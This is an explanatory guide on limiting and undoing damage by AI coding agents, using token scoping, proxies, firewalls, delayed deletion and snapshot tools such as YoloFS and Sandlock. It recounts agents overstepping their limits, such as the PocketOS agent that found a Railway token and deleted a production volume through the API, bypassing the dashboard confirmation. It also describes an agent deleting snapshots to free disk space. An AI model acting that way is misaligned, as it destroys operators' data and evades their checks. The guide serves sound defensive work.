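GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON bookings TO agent;
```

If this account has no other permissions, it can read and add bookings, but it can't change or delete them or empty the table. A similar separation of permissions in Railway's tokens would have blocked `volumeDelete`. Ana has to correct bookings and remove the agent's test data herself, or grant the agent more permissions. Granting `UPDATE` would let it correct bookings, but a mistaken update can blank every customer's name without deleting a row.

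Tokens can also expire. If Crane's token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But short lifetimes interrupt long jobs, and an expired token produces the same kind of login error that started the trouble at PocketOS. An agent that gets this error should not have access to any other token.

### Keeping the token out of the agent's reach

A proxy running outside the agent's VM or sandbox can let the agent use a service without holding the access token. The agent sends the proxy a request without the token, and the proxy adds the token and forwards the request to the provider. The agent can't copy the token, print it in a log or use it for anything the proxy doesn't forward.

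If PocketOS had kept all its Railway tokens in such a proxy, the agent's search would have found none. But a proxy that adds an account-wide token to every request would have made the deletion easier, because the agent wouldn't have needed to search. So the proxy also has to check what each request does. This is harder than usual with Railway's API because requests to delete a volume go to the same address as other requests. Only the text inside a request names the action, so a rule that checks only the address can't distinguish deleting a volume from adding a domain.

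Ana would have to run the proxy and write rules for each service. For encrypted connections, she would usually also have to make the VM trust the proxy's certificate. Some command-line tools won't start without a token, so she may have to give them a dummy one. If a service requires the client to sign each request with a secret key, the proxy must be able to do the signing.

Some providers offer a simpler option. In January, three months before the deletion, Railway (2026) introduced a login for outside tools that lets users choose which workspaces or projects to share. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own MCP server uses a browser login and short-lived tokens, stores none on disk and gives the agent a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, and an old token in a forgotten file still works, so his claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to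 go rogue is too strong.

Before starting the agent, Ana can look for such files. She should run these commands from the agent's account, inside the VM if it has one:

```
env | cut -d= -f1 | grep -iE 'token|secret|key|password'
grep -rIliE 'token|secret|api_key|password' ~ /work
```

The first lists environment variables with suspicious names, and the second lists text files that contain similar words. Both print only names, so the secrets don't appear on the screen. The search will turn up many harmless files and miss some real secrets. If the agent has root, Ana needs to search the whole disk. She should delete any key the agent doesn't need and cancel it at the provider, in case another copy exists.

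### Closing the network

A firewall on the host can block every outbound connection except those to servers on an approved list. If Railway's API had not been on the list, the agent at PocketOS could still have found the token and written the command, but the firewall would have blocked the request. This works even if the token has full permissions and nobody knows it is there.

A firewall allowlist works only when the task doesn't need the provider. If the agent had needed to deploy code to staging through Railway, Railway's API would have been on the list, and a firewall that checks only the server's name can't separate staging from production. Using different providers for the two would solve this, but staging would then be a poorer test of the real system.

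Closing the network by default blocks package downloads, documentation and test services until somebody approves each one. Ana will probably spend the first few days adding servers to the list of approved ones. If the project changes little, the list will soon need few additions, but the firewall will keep blocking an agent that researches new libraries.

### Approval and delayed deletion

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete on its own. Typing the volume's name wouldn't be enough, because an agent can do that too. A message to a second person's phone would work if the provider refused to delete anything until that person replied. At PocketOS, this would have stopped the deletion even though Railway had accepted the token.

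The provider has to enforce the approval on every route to the data. Railway's dashboard already had a confirmation step for deleting a project and could hold changes for review, but the agent bypassed the dashboard by calling the API.

Getting a second person to approve each deletion takes time, and is impossible in a company with one employee. It also breaks scripts that create and delete test volumes all day, so those scripts need an exemption that covers only test data. If only production deletions need approval, requests will be rare enough for people to read them.

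Delayed deletion doesn't require a person to be available when the agent deletes something. The provider marks the data as deleted and takes it out of use, but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour delay from the dashboard to the API after the PocketOS deletion, and Abdelwahab says it now delays the removal of backups too. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so with this delay he would have had a short outage instead of losing a weekend. The delay has little downside for customers, although those who want their data erased immediately have to wait, and the provider has to store it for two more days.

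A business that closes at weekends can miss the whole 48-hour period, because a volume that an agent deletes at six on Friday evening can be restored only until six on Sunday. The delay also covers only deletions that go through Railway's API. An agent with the database's own password can bypass the API and run `DROP TABLE bookings`. This removes the table but leaves the volume in place, so there is no deleted volume to restore.

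## How can an agent's changes be undone?

After an agent deletes the wrong folder, the owner can restore it only if an earlier copy survives. Git, filesystem snapshots and backups all keep such copies, but they differ in which files they cover, who can delete the copies, and how much good work a restore discards along with the damage.

### Copy-on-write

A copy-on-write filesystem copies data only when that data changes, so taking a snapshot doesn't require copying every file. A snapshot that did copy every file would need as much space as the original.

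| | Blocks in the current file | Blocks in the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the snapshot | 10, 11, 12 | 10, 11, 12 |
| After the agent edits the middle | 10, 57, 12 | 10, 11, 12 |
| After the agent deletes the file | none | 10, 11, 12 |

The snapshot begins as a second list of the file's blocks, 10, 11 and 12, so making it takes almost no time or space. When the agent edits the middle of the file, the filesystem writes the new data to a free block, number 57, and leaves block 11 unchanged. Deleting the file removes the current list, but the filesystem can't reuse blocks 10, 11 and 12 while the snapshot refers to them.

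Deleting a file therefore frees no space until the snapshots containing it are deleted too. A snapshot also won't help if the disk fails, because its blocks are on the same disk.

### Git and hidden repositories

Git saves a version of the project at each commit and can later restore one file or all of them, but not uncommitted edits. Zhong and colleagues add that it misses files outside the repository and any files inside that the user has told Git to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which an agent can delete, and the junction script deleted most of it.

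Some harnesses fill part of this gap with a second, hidden Git repository. Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, saves the project's files to one after every edit or command. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agent systems recover from failures, reports that these snapshots include files that the project's own repository doesn't track. The hidden repository has no copy of the photographs in Ana's home directory, so although Cline's *Checkpoints* says the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero", that may be true only of many mistakes in the project folder.

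Hermes takes a snapshot before it edits a file or runs a command that it recognises as destructive. It could easily miss a deletion inside a Python script, as other command filters do. By default, Hermes keeps 20 snapshots per project and skips files larger than 10 MB. Users have to turn snapshots on because most people never roll back and the stored copies take up a fair amount of space, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*. The copies are in `~/.hermes`, so `rm -rf ~/` would delete them along with the project.

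Docker's own agent takes snapshots less often. Docker's *Snapshots* describes one at each turn boundary in the conversation, and a single turn can include many commands.

Restoring the files can leave the agent's conversation out of date. Suppose an agent fixes a bug and runs the tests, which pass. The user then restores the files from before the fix but keeps the conversation. The model's input still includes the passing test results, so the agent may carry on as if the bug were gone. Cline lets users restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring both removes the contradiction, but it also removes the agent's record of what went wrong.

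Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *AgentRewind* by restoring both to the same point and adding a summary of the failed attempt. They tested it with two OpenAI models on 82 long engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. With both models, it completed more tasks than an agent that continued from its current state or one that started over. Undoing changes can therefore help an agent finish its work as well as repair damage.

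### Filesystems, layers and whole machines

Btrfs and ZFS are filesystems with copy-on-write snapshots built in. If `/home` is its own section of a Btrfs disk, root can save every home directory on the machine with one command:

```
btrfs subvolume snapshot -r /home /snapshots/home-1400
```

The `-r` option makes the snapshot read-only. The snapshot includes ignored and uncommitted files, and it doesn't matter which program later damages them. Ana can copy a single lost folder out of it or restore all of `/home` to its state at two o'clock. Restoring all of `/home` also discards everything she has done since then, because the snapshot doesn't distinguish her changes from the agent's. Zhong and colleagues add that people whose files are on another filesystem have to move them first, and that rolling back ZFS discards whatever came after the snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong.

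OverlayFS, a part of Linux, keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files. It places an empty writable layer over a read-only one and shows the agent the two combined. Edited files go into the writable layer, and deleting a file adds a marker there that hides the original. The owner can undo all the changes by deleting the writable layer.

OverlayFS has to copy a file into the upper layer before renaming it, so moving a 10 GB video means writing 10 GB. The upper layer also doesn't record which command made which change. To undo only the last of 20 commands, the harness would have to add a new layer before each command, and lookups get slower as the number of layers grows. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 layers.

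A VM snapshot saves the guest's whole disk and sometimes its memory. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, pauses the machine briefly, saves its files and running programs, and can start new machines from the saved state. Snapshots suit system administration, where one upgrade can change thousands of files. But restoring a snapshot also discards any good work done in the guest since it was taken, and it doesn't undo changes to a folder shared from the host.

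| Method | What it records | Who can destroy the record | Smallest change it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | committed files in the project | anyone who can write to `.git` | one file from one commit |
| Hidden Git repository | most project files | often any program running as the user | one edit, command or turn |
| Btrfs or ZFS | a chosen part of the filesystem | root on the same machine | one file, back to the last snapshot |
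| OverlayFS | all changes in one session | anyone who can reach the upper layer directly | usually the whole session |
| VM snapshot | guest's disk, sometimes its memory | whoever controls the VM from outside | usually the whole guest |
| Off-machine backup | whatever the owner selected | anyone whose login allows deletion | one file, often back to the previous day |

### Undoing failed commands automatically

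*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) treats each command like a database transaction, which either takes full effect or changes nothing. The sandbox runs harmless commands such as `ls` directly and blocks those on a list of dangerous ones. For any other command, it copies the workspace, runs the command and checks the exit code, which is normally 0 if the program succeeded. If the code is 0, the sandbox discards the copy. Otherwise it restores the workspace from the copy.

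Yan tested ten scenarios on a Python project of about 250 MB. The sandbox blocked all 20 attempts to run a command on its blocklist and restored the workspace after all 20 deliberate failures. The model had about 26 million parameters, far fewer than the models in commercial coding agents, but its size hardly affects whether the copying works.

The sandbox adds more delay than the paper claims. Installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the increase between those two times is 39%. Most of the delay comes from copying the files one by one, which the prototype does even though its disk uses ZFS. At the same speed, copying a 10 GB workspace would add more than a minute to each command.

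Exit codes are also a poor test of whether a command did damage. If an agent means to delete `build` but runs `rm -rf src`, `rm` deletes the source code and returns 0, so the sandbox discards the only remaining copy. The test program `pytest` returns 1 when a test fails, so the sandbox would erase any report the agent needs to fix the bug.

In Wang and Zheng's Sandlock, a supervisor redirects a command's writes to a separate directory and combines them with the real files whenever the command reads. Afterwards, whoever runs the sandbox can choose to commit the changes to the real files, discard them, or keep them apart for inspection.

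Sandlock's dry-run mode previews a command's changes by running it in the sandbox. The command follows links as it would in a real run, whereas a tool that only lists files may skip them. But Sandlock doesn't capture network effects, so a dry run of a script that deletes a cloud server would really delete it unless the sandbox blocked the connection.

Wang and Zheng report ten checks, none of which tests committing or aborting. Sandlock can also use a separate filesystem, BranchFS, to hold the changes. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, BranchFS cut write speeds by about 85%, and a bug stopped it after the first build of the Linux kernel.

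### How YoloFS records changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem, to go further than these tools. It sits between the agent's commands and all the real files, inside and outside the project. It stages every change, takes a snapshot after each command, and prompts the user about access to particular paths.

YoloFS keeps the contents of new and changed files in a store, as numbered files. A table in memory, which the paper calls the override tree, lists what the agent finds at each changed path: a numbered file from the store, a real file (possibly under a new name), or nothing. A journal on disk records every change to the table.

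Zhong and colleagues trace a short sequence of changes through the journal. In a version with more familiar names, the real folder `notes` contains `draft.txt`, `final.txt` and `plan.txt`.

| What the agent does | Journal record | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Empties `notes/draft.txt` and writes new text | `S notes/draft.txt 1 notes/draft.txt` | the path now leads to stored file 1 instead of the real file |
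| Deletes `notes/final.txt` | `D notes/final.txt notes/final.txt` | the path now leads to nothing |
| Renames `draft.txt` to `final.txt` | `R notes/draft.txt notes/final.txt 1 ∅` | stored file 1 moves to a path that was empty |
| Creates the folder `archive` | `S archive/ 2 ∅` | a new folder, number 2, is at a path that was empty |
| Moves `notes` to `archive/2026` | `R notes/ archive/2026/ notes/ ∅` | the new path leads to the real folder |

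S, D and R stand for stage, delete and rename. The last part of each record shows what the path led to before the change, with ∅ for nothing. Writing the new text needs no separate record because the text goes straight into stored file 1.

The agent now sees `archive/2026` with two files in it, `final.txt` and `plan.txt`. On the real disk, `notes` still contains all three original files. The last step took no longer than it would for an empty folder, because YoloFS only changed where the path leads.

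At the end, the user reviews the net changes and commits them, aborts them or leaves them staged. The agent can't commit or abort them. Aborting clears the journal and the stored files. Committing makes the real disk match the agent's view. If the computer crashes before the commit, YoloFS can rebuild its table from the journal.

### Going back, and asking about each path

After each command, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent then writes to a stored file again, YoloFS keeps the old version and saves the new one under a new number, which is copy-on-write for whole files instead of blocks.

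To undo its deletion of `final.txt`, the agent can return to the marker after the first command. YoloFS then rebuilds the table using only the first record, so `draft.txt` has its new text and `final.txt` again leads to the real file. YoloFS keeps the later records, so the user can still see what the agent tried, and the agent can go forward again if returning was a mistake.

Restoring files can't undo the leak of a login key, so YoloFS also lets the user give each path one of five policies.

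| Policy | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| allow | yes | yes |
| write-ask | yes | asks the user |
| read-only | yes | no |
| ask | asks the user | asks the user |
| deny | no | no |

A folder's policy applies to everything inside it unless a more specific one overrides it. When a command needs permission, YoloFS pauses it and shows a prompt such as "Read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`?", which most users can judge more easily than a 300-character shell command. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the request. Users can save an answer as a rule, but the agent can't change the rules.

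### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues first tested whether an agent would notice unexpected damage. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroys files. In one, a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes) also deletes source files. The destructive code was sometimes visible in a short script and sometimes hidden behind several scripts or inside a compiled program.

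Claude Code with YoloFS undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks, without being told to look for it. After the linter deleted two files, the agent noted that this "seems unusual for a linting tool" and undid the deletions. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked for permission to leave its sandbox in all 11, but its prompts showed only the command, so a user might well have agreed.

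In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal for a deployment. The other two scripts reset configuration files. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. The tests don't show whether a real user would have, because a program played the user throughout, and people get less careful as they approve more changes.

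The second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Some paths were inside the project, some were outside, and some went through links.

| | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code, but only to the same level as Codex. The count covers times when the agent needed an answer to continue, so it appears to exclude the final review, which is the main thing users have to do with YoloFS.

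The authors designed both sets of tasks themselves. The 11 projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, and two missing files are much easier to notice in a project that small than after a build that changed 5,000 files. Claude Code and Copilot ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex ran GPT-5.3-Codex, and Gemini CLI ran a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. All of these models are older than those in the accidents of July and August 2026. A newer model might spot more of the damage, but staging would still be needed if it missed any.

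YoloFS slows most work only slightly. It read and wrote a staged 1 GB file at speeds within 2% of those of ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. In a test that repeatedly edited and rebuilt the Linux kernel, YoloFS kept up with ext4 until the end, when committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

But the 1 GB file was already in the store. When an agent first opens a real file for writing, YoloFS copies the whole file, so changing one row of a 40 GB database would mean copying 40 GB. Btrfs would copy only the blocks that changed. So YoloFS suits source code better than large databases.

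### What a rollback can't reverse

A rollback restores only the files and programs it covers, so it can't recall an email, reverse a payment or undo a command sent to a cloud provider. If the agent deletes a rented database, the operator can recover it only if the provider delays deletion or keeps backups. Yan suggests pairing each remote action with another that reverses it. For example, if the agent rents a server and a later step fails, the harness cancels the server. This doesn't work for actions that can't be reversed, such as sending a letter to a customer. A leaked password also can't be made secret again, but the operator can replace it.

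A rollback can even cause an agent to repeat a remote action. Suppose an agent sends an invoice and then damages the accounts folder. Ana restores both the folder and the agent to a point before the invoice. Neither now has a record of the invoice, so the agent sends it again. Wu and colleagues replayed 347 recorded tasks in five agent systems and found that mismatches between the restored state and everything else were common in all the designs they tested. Ana should check the provider's records before she lets a restored agent continue.

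Damage can also go unnoticed until after the good snapshots are gone. If Ana keeps hourly snapshots for two days and an agent empties a folder of tax records on Monday, the last good copy disappears on Wednesday, but she may not open the folder until spring. Hermes's limit of 20 snapshots could be reached in a single afternoon.

### Where to keep the snapshots and backups

An agent with root can delete the Btrfs or ZFS snapshots on its own machine, and could do so through a repair that looks sensible. A careless `rm -rf /*` wouldn't delete them, because the kernel doesn't let even root remove files from a read-only snapshot.

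Suppose the disk fills up. The agent deletes 50 GB of old data, but the free space hardly changes because the snapshots still refer to the same blocks. It finds that the snapshots are using most of the disk and deletes them with `btrfs subvolume delete`. This frees the space but also destroys the only copy of anything Ana needed from those 50 GB.

YoloFS rejects commits and rule changes requested by the agent's commands, but it runs in the same kernel as those commands, and root can load new code into that kernel. For a root agent, the host should therefore take the snapshots from outside the VM. The guest must also have no login for the hypervisor or cloud account that manages them.

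Snapshots on the host can be lost if that computer breaks or goes missing. A backup on another machine protects against this, but if the guest logs in to the backup server to send its files, the agent can use the same login, and can delete the backups if the login allows it. It's safer for the host or the backup server to fetch the files, so the guest has no login to misuse. If the guest has to send them, its login should allow it to add new backups but not change or delete old ones.

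The backup also has to keep old versions. Otherwise the next backup run will replace the good files with the damaged ones, as a synchronisation program does. Ana should occasionally restore a folder from the backup to make sure it works.

### Restoring an agent that edits itself

If the agent's code and memory are on the guest's disk, restoring a VM snapshot reverts them too. This removes every self-edit made since the snapshot, good or bad. It also removes any notes the agent made about the failure, so the same request can lead to the same mistake. The supervisor on the host can keep a short account of the failure and add it to the agent's instructions after the restore.

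Restoring only the project causes the opposite problem. The agent's memory may record that it has converted the data to a new format, even though the restored files are in the old one.

The newest snapshot may also be the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically sound snapshot can still contain a plan based on outdated assumptions. If an agent wrote a note three weeks ago that folders named `cache` are safe to delete, every snapshot since then contains that note. To get rid of it, Ana would have to restore a snapshot from before it was written, or just delete the note.

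Undoing one edit and keeping the later ones is often better, but the agent has to save the right information before the edit. If it changes a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the new setting doesn't show what the old one was. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) asked a model to improve a simulated harness in 600 tasks and to write an undo procedure for each edit. For 197 (41%) of the 478 edits that improved the harness, the undo procedure failed a test across a range of starting states.

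Giving the model a larger set of undo commands and several more attempts rescued 180 of the 197. A simpler method saves only the parts of the harness that an edit touches and restores them later. It did better in a separate test, where the harness had changed again since the edit.

| | Undo written by the model | Saved copy of the affected parts |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes were to other parts | 243 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
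| Later changes were to the same parts | 131 of 300 | 159 of 300 |

The harness existed only in memory, and the test didn't cover outside services or unmanaged programs. Still, the test supports committing the agent's files to Git, which most programmers already have, before and after every self-edit, and keeping a copy of the repository on the host. Neither method did well when two edits touched the same part, so in that case someone has to decide which change to keep.

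### How often to take a snapshot

If failures are spread evenly over time, the average failure comes halfway between two snapshots. Restoring the earlier one then loses half an interval of work. A full rollback also loses any work done between the failure and the moment someone notices it. With T for the interval and d for that delay:

average loss = T/2 + d

| Interval | Noticed at once | Noticed after two hours |
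|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |

If a failure goes unnoticed for a few hours, taking snapshots every ten minutes instead of every hour makes little difference. Restoring only the damaged files from the snapshot helps more, because it keeps the rest of the later work.

Frequent snapshots have a cost too. If each one holds up the agent for a time c, and failures are on average M apart, the total time lost is smallest when

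T = √(2cM)

In the earlier illustration, a developer's agent destroys something once every two years, or about every 4,000 working hours. If a snapshot takes two seconds, as Yan's file copying did, the best interval between snapshots is a little over two hours. With a copy-on-write snapshot that takes a twentieth of a second, it falls to 20 minutes. The formula counts only hours of work, so someone with irreplaceable files should take snapshots more often than this.

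Failures happen when the agent runs a command, so they aren't spread evenly over time. Taking a snapshot after each command, as Cline and YoloFS do, limits the loss to the work of the command that failed, if somebody notices the failure straight away. It also avoids filling the disk with identical snapshots while the agent is idle.

Old snapshots can be further apart. Keeping 24 hourly, 30 daily and 12 monthly ones covers a year with 66 snapshots, whereas hourly ones alone would need 8,760. However, the wider gaps make recovery less precise. If Ana notices in June that an agent damaged a file in late March, the best copy left may be from the beginning of March, and a file she created and lost within that month may not be in any snapshot.
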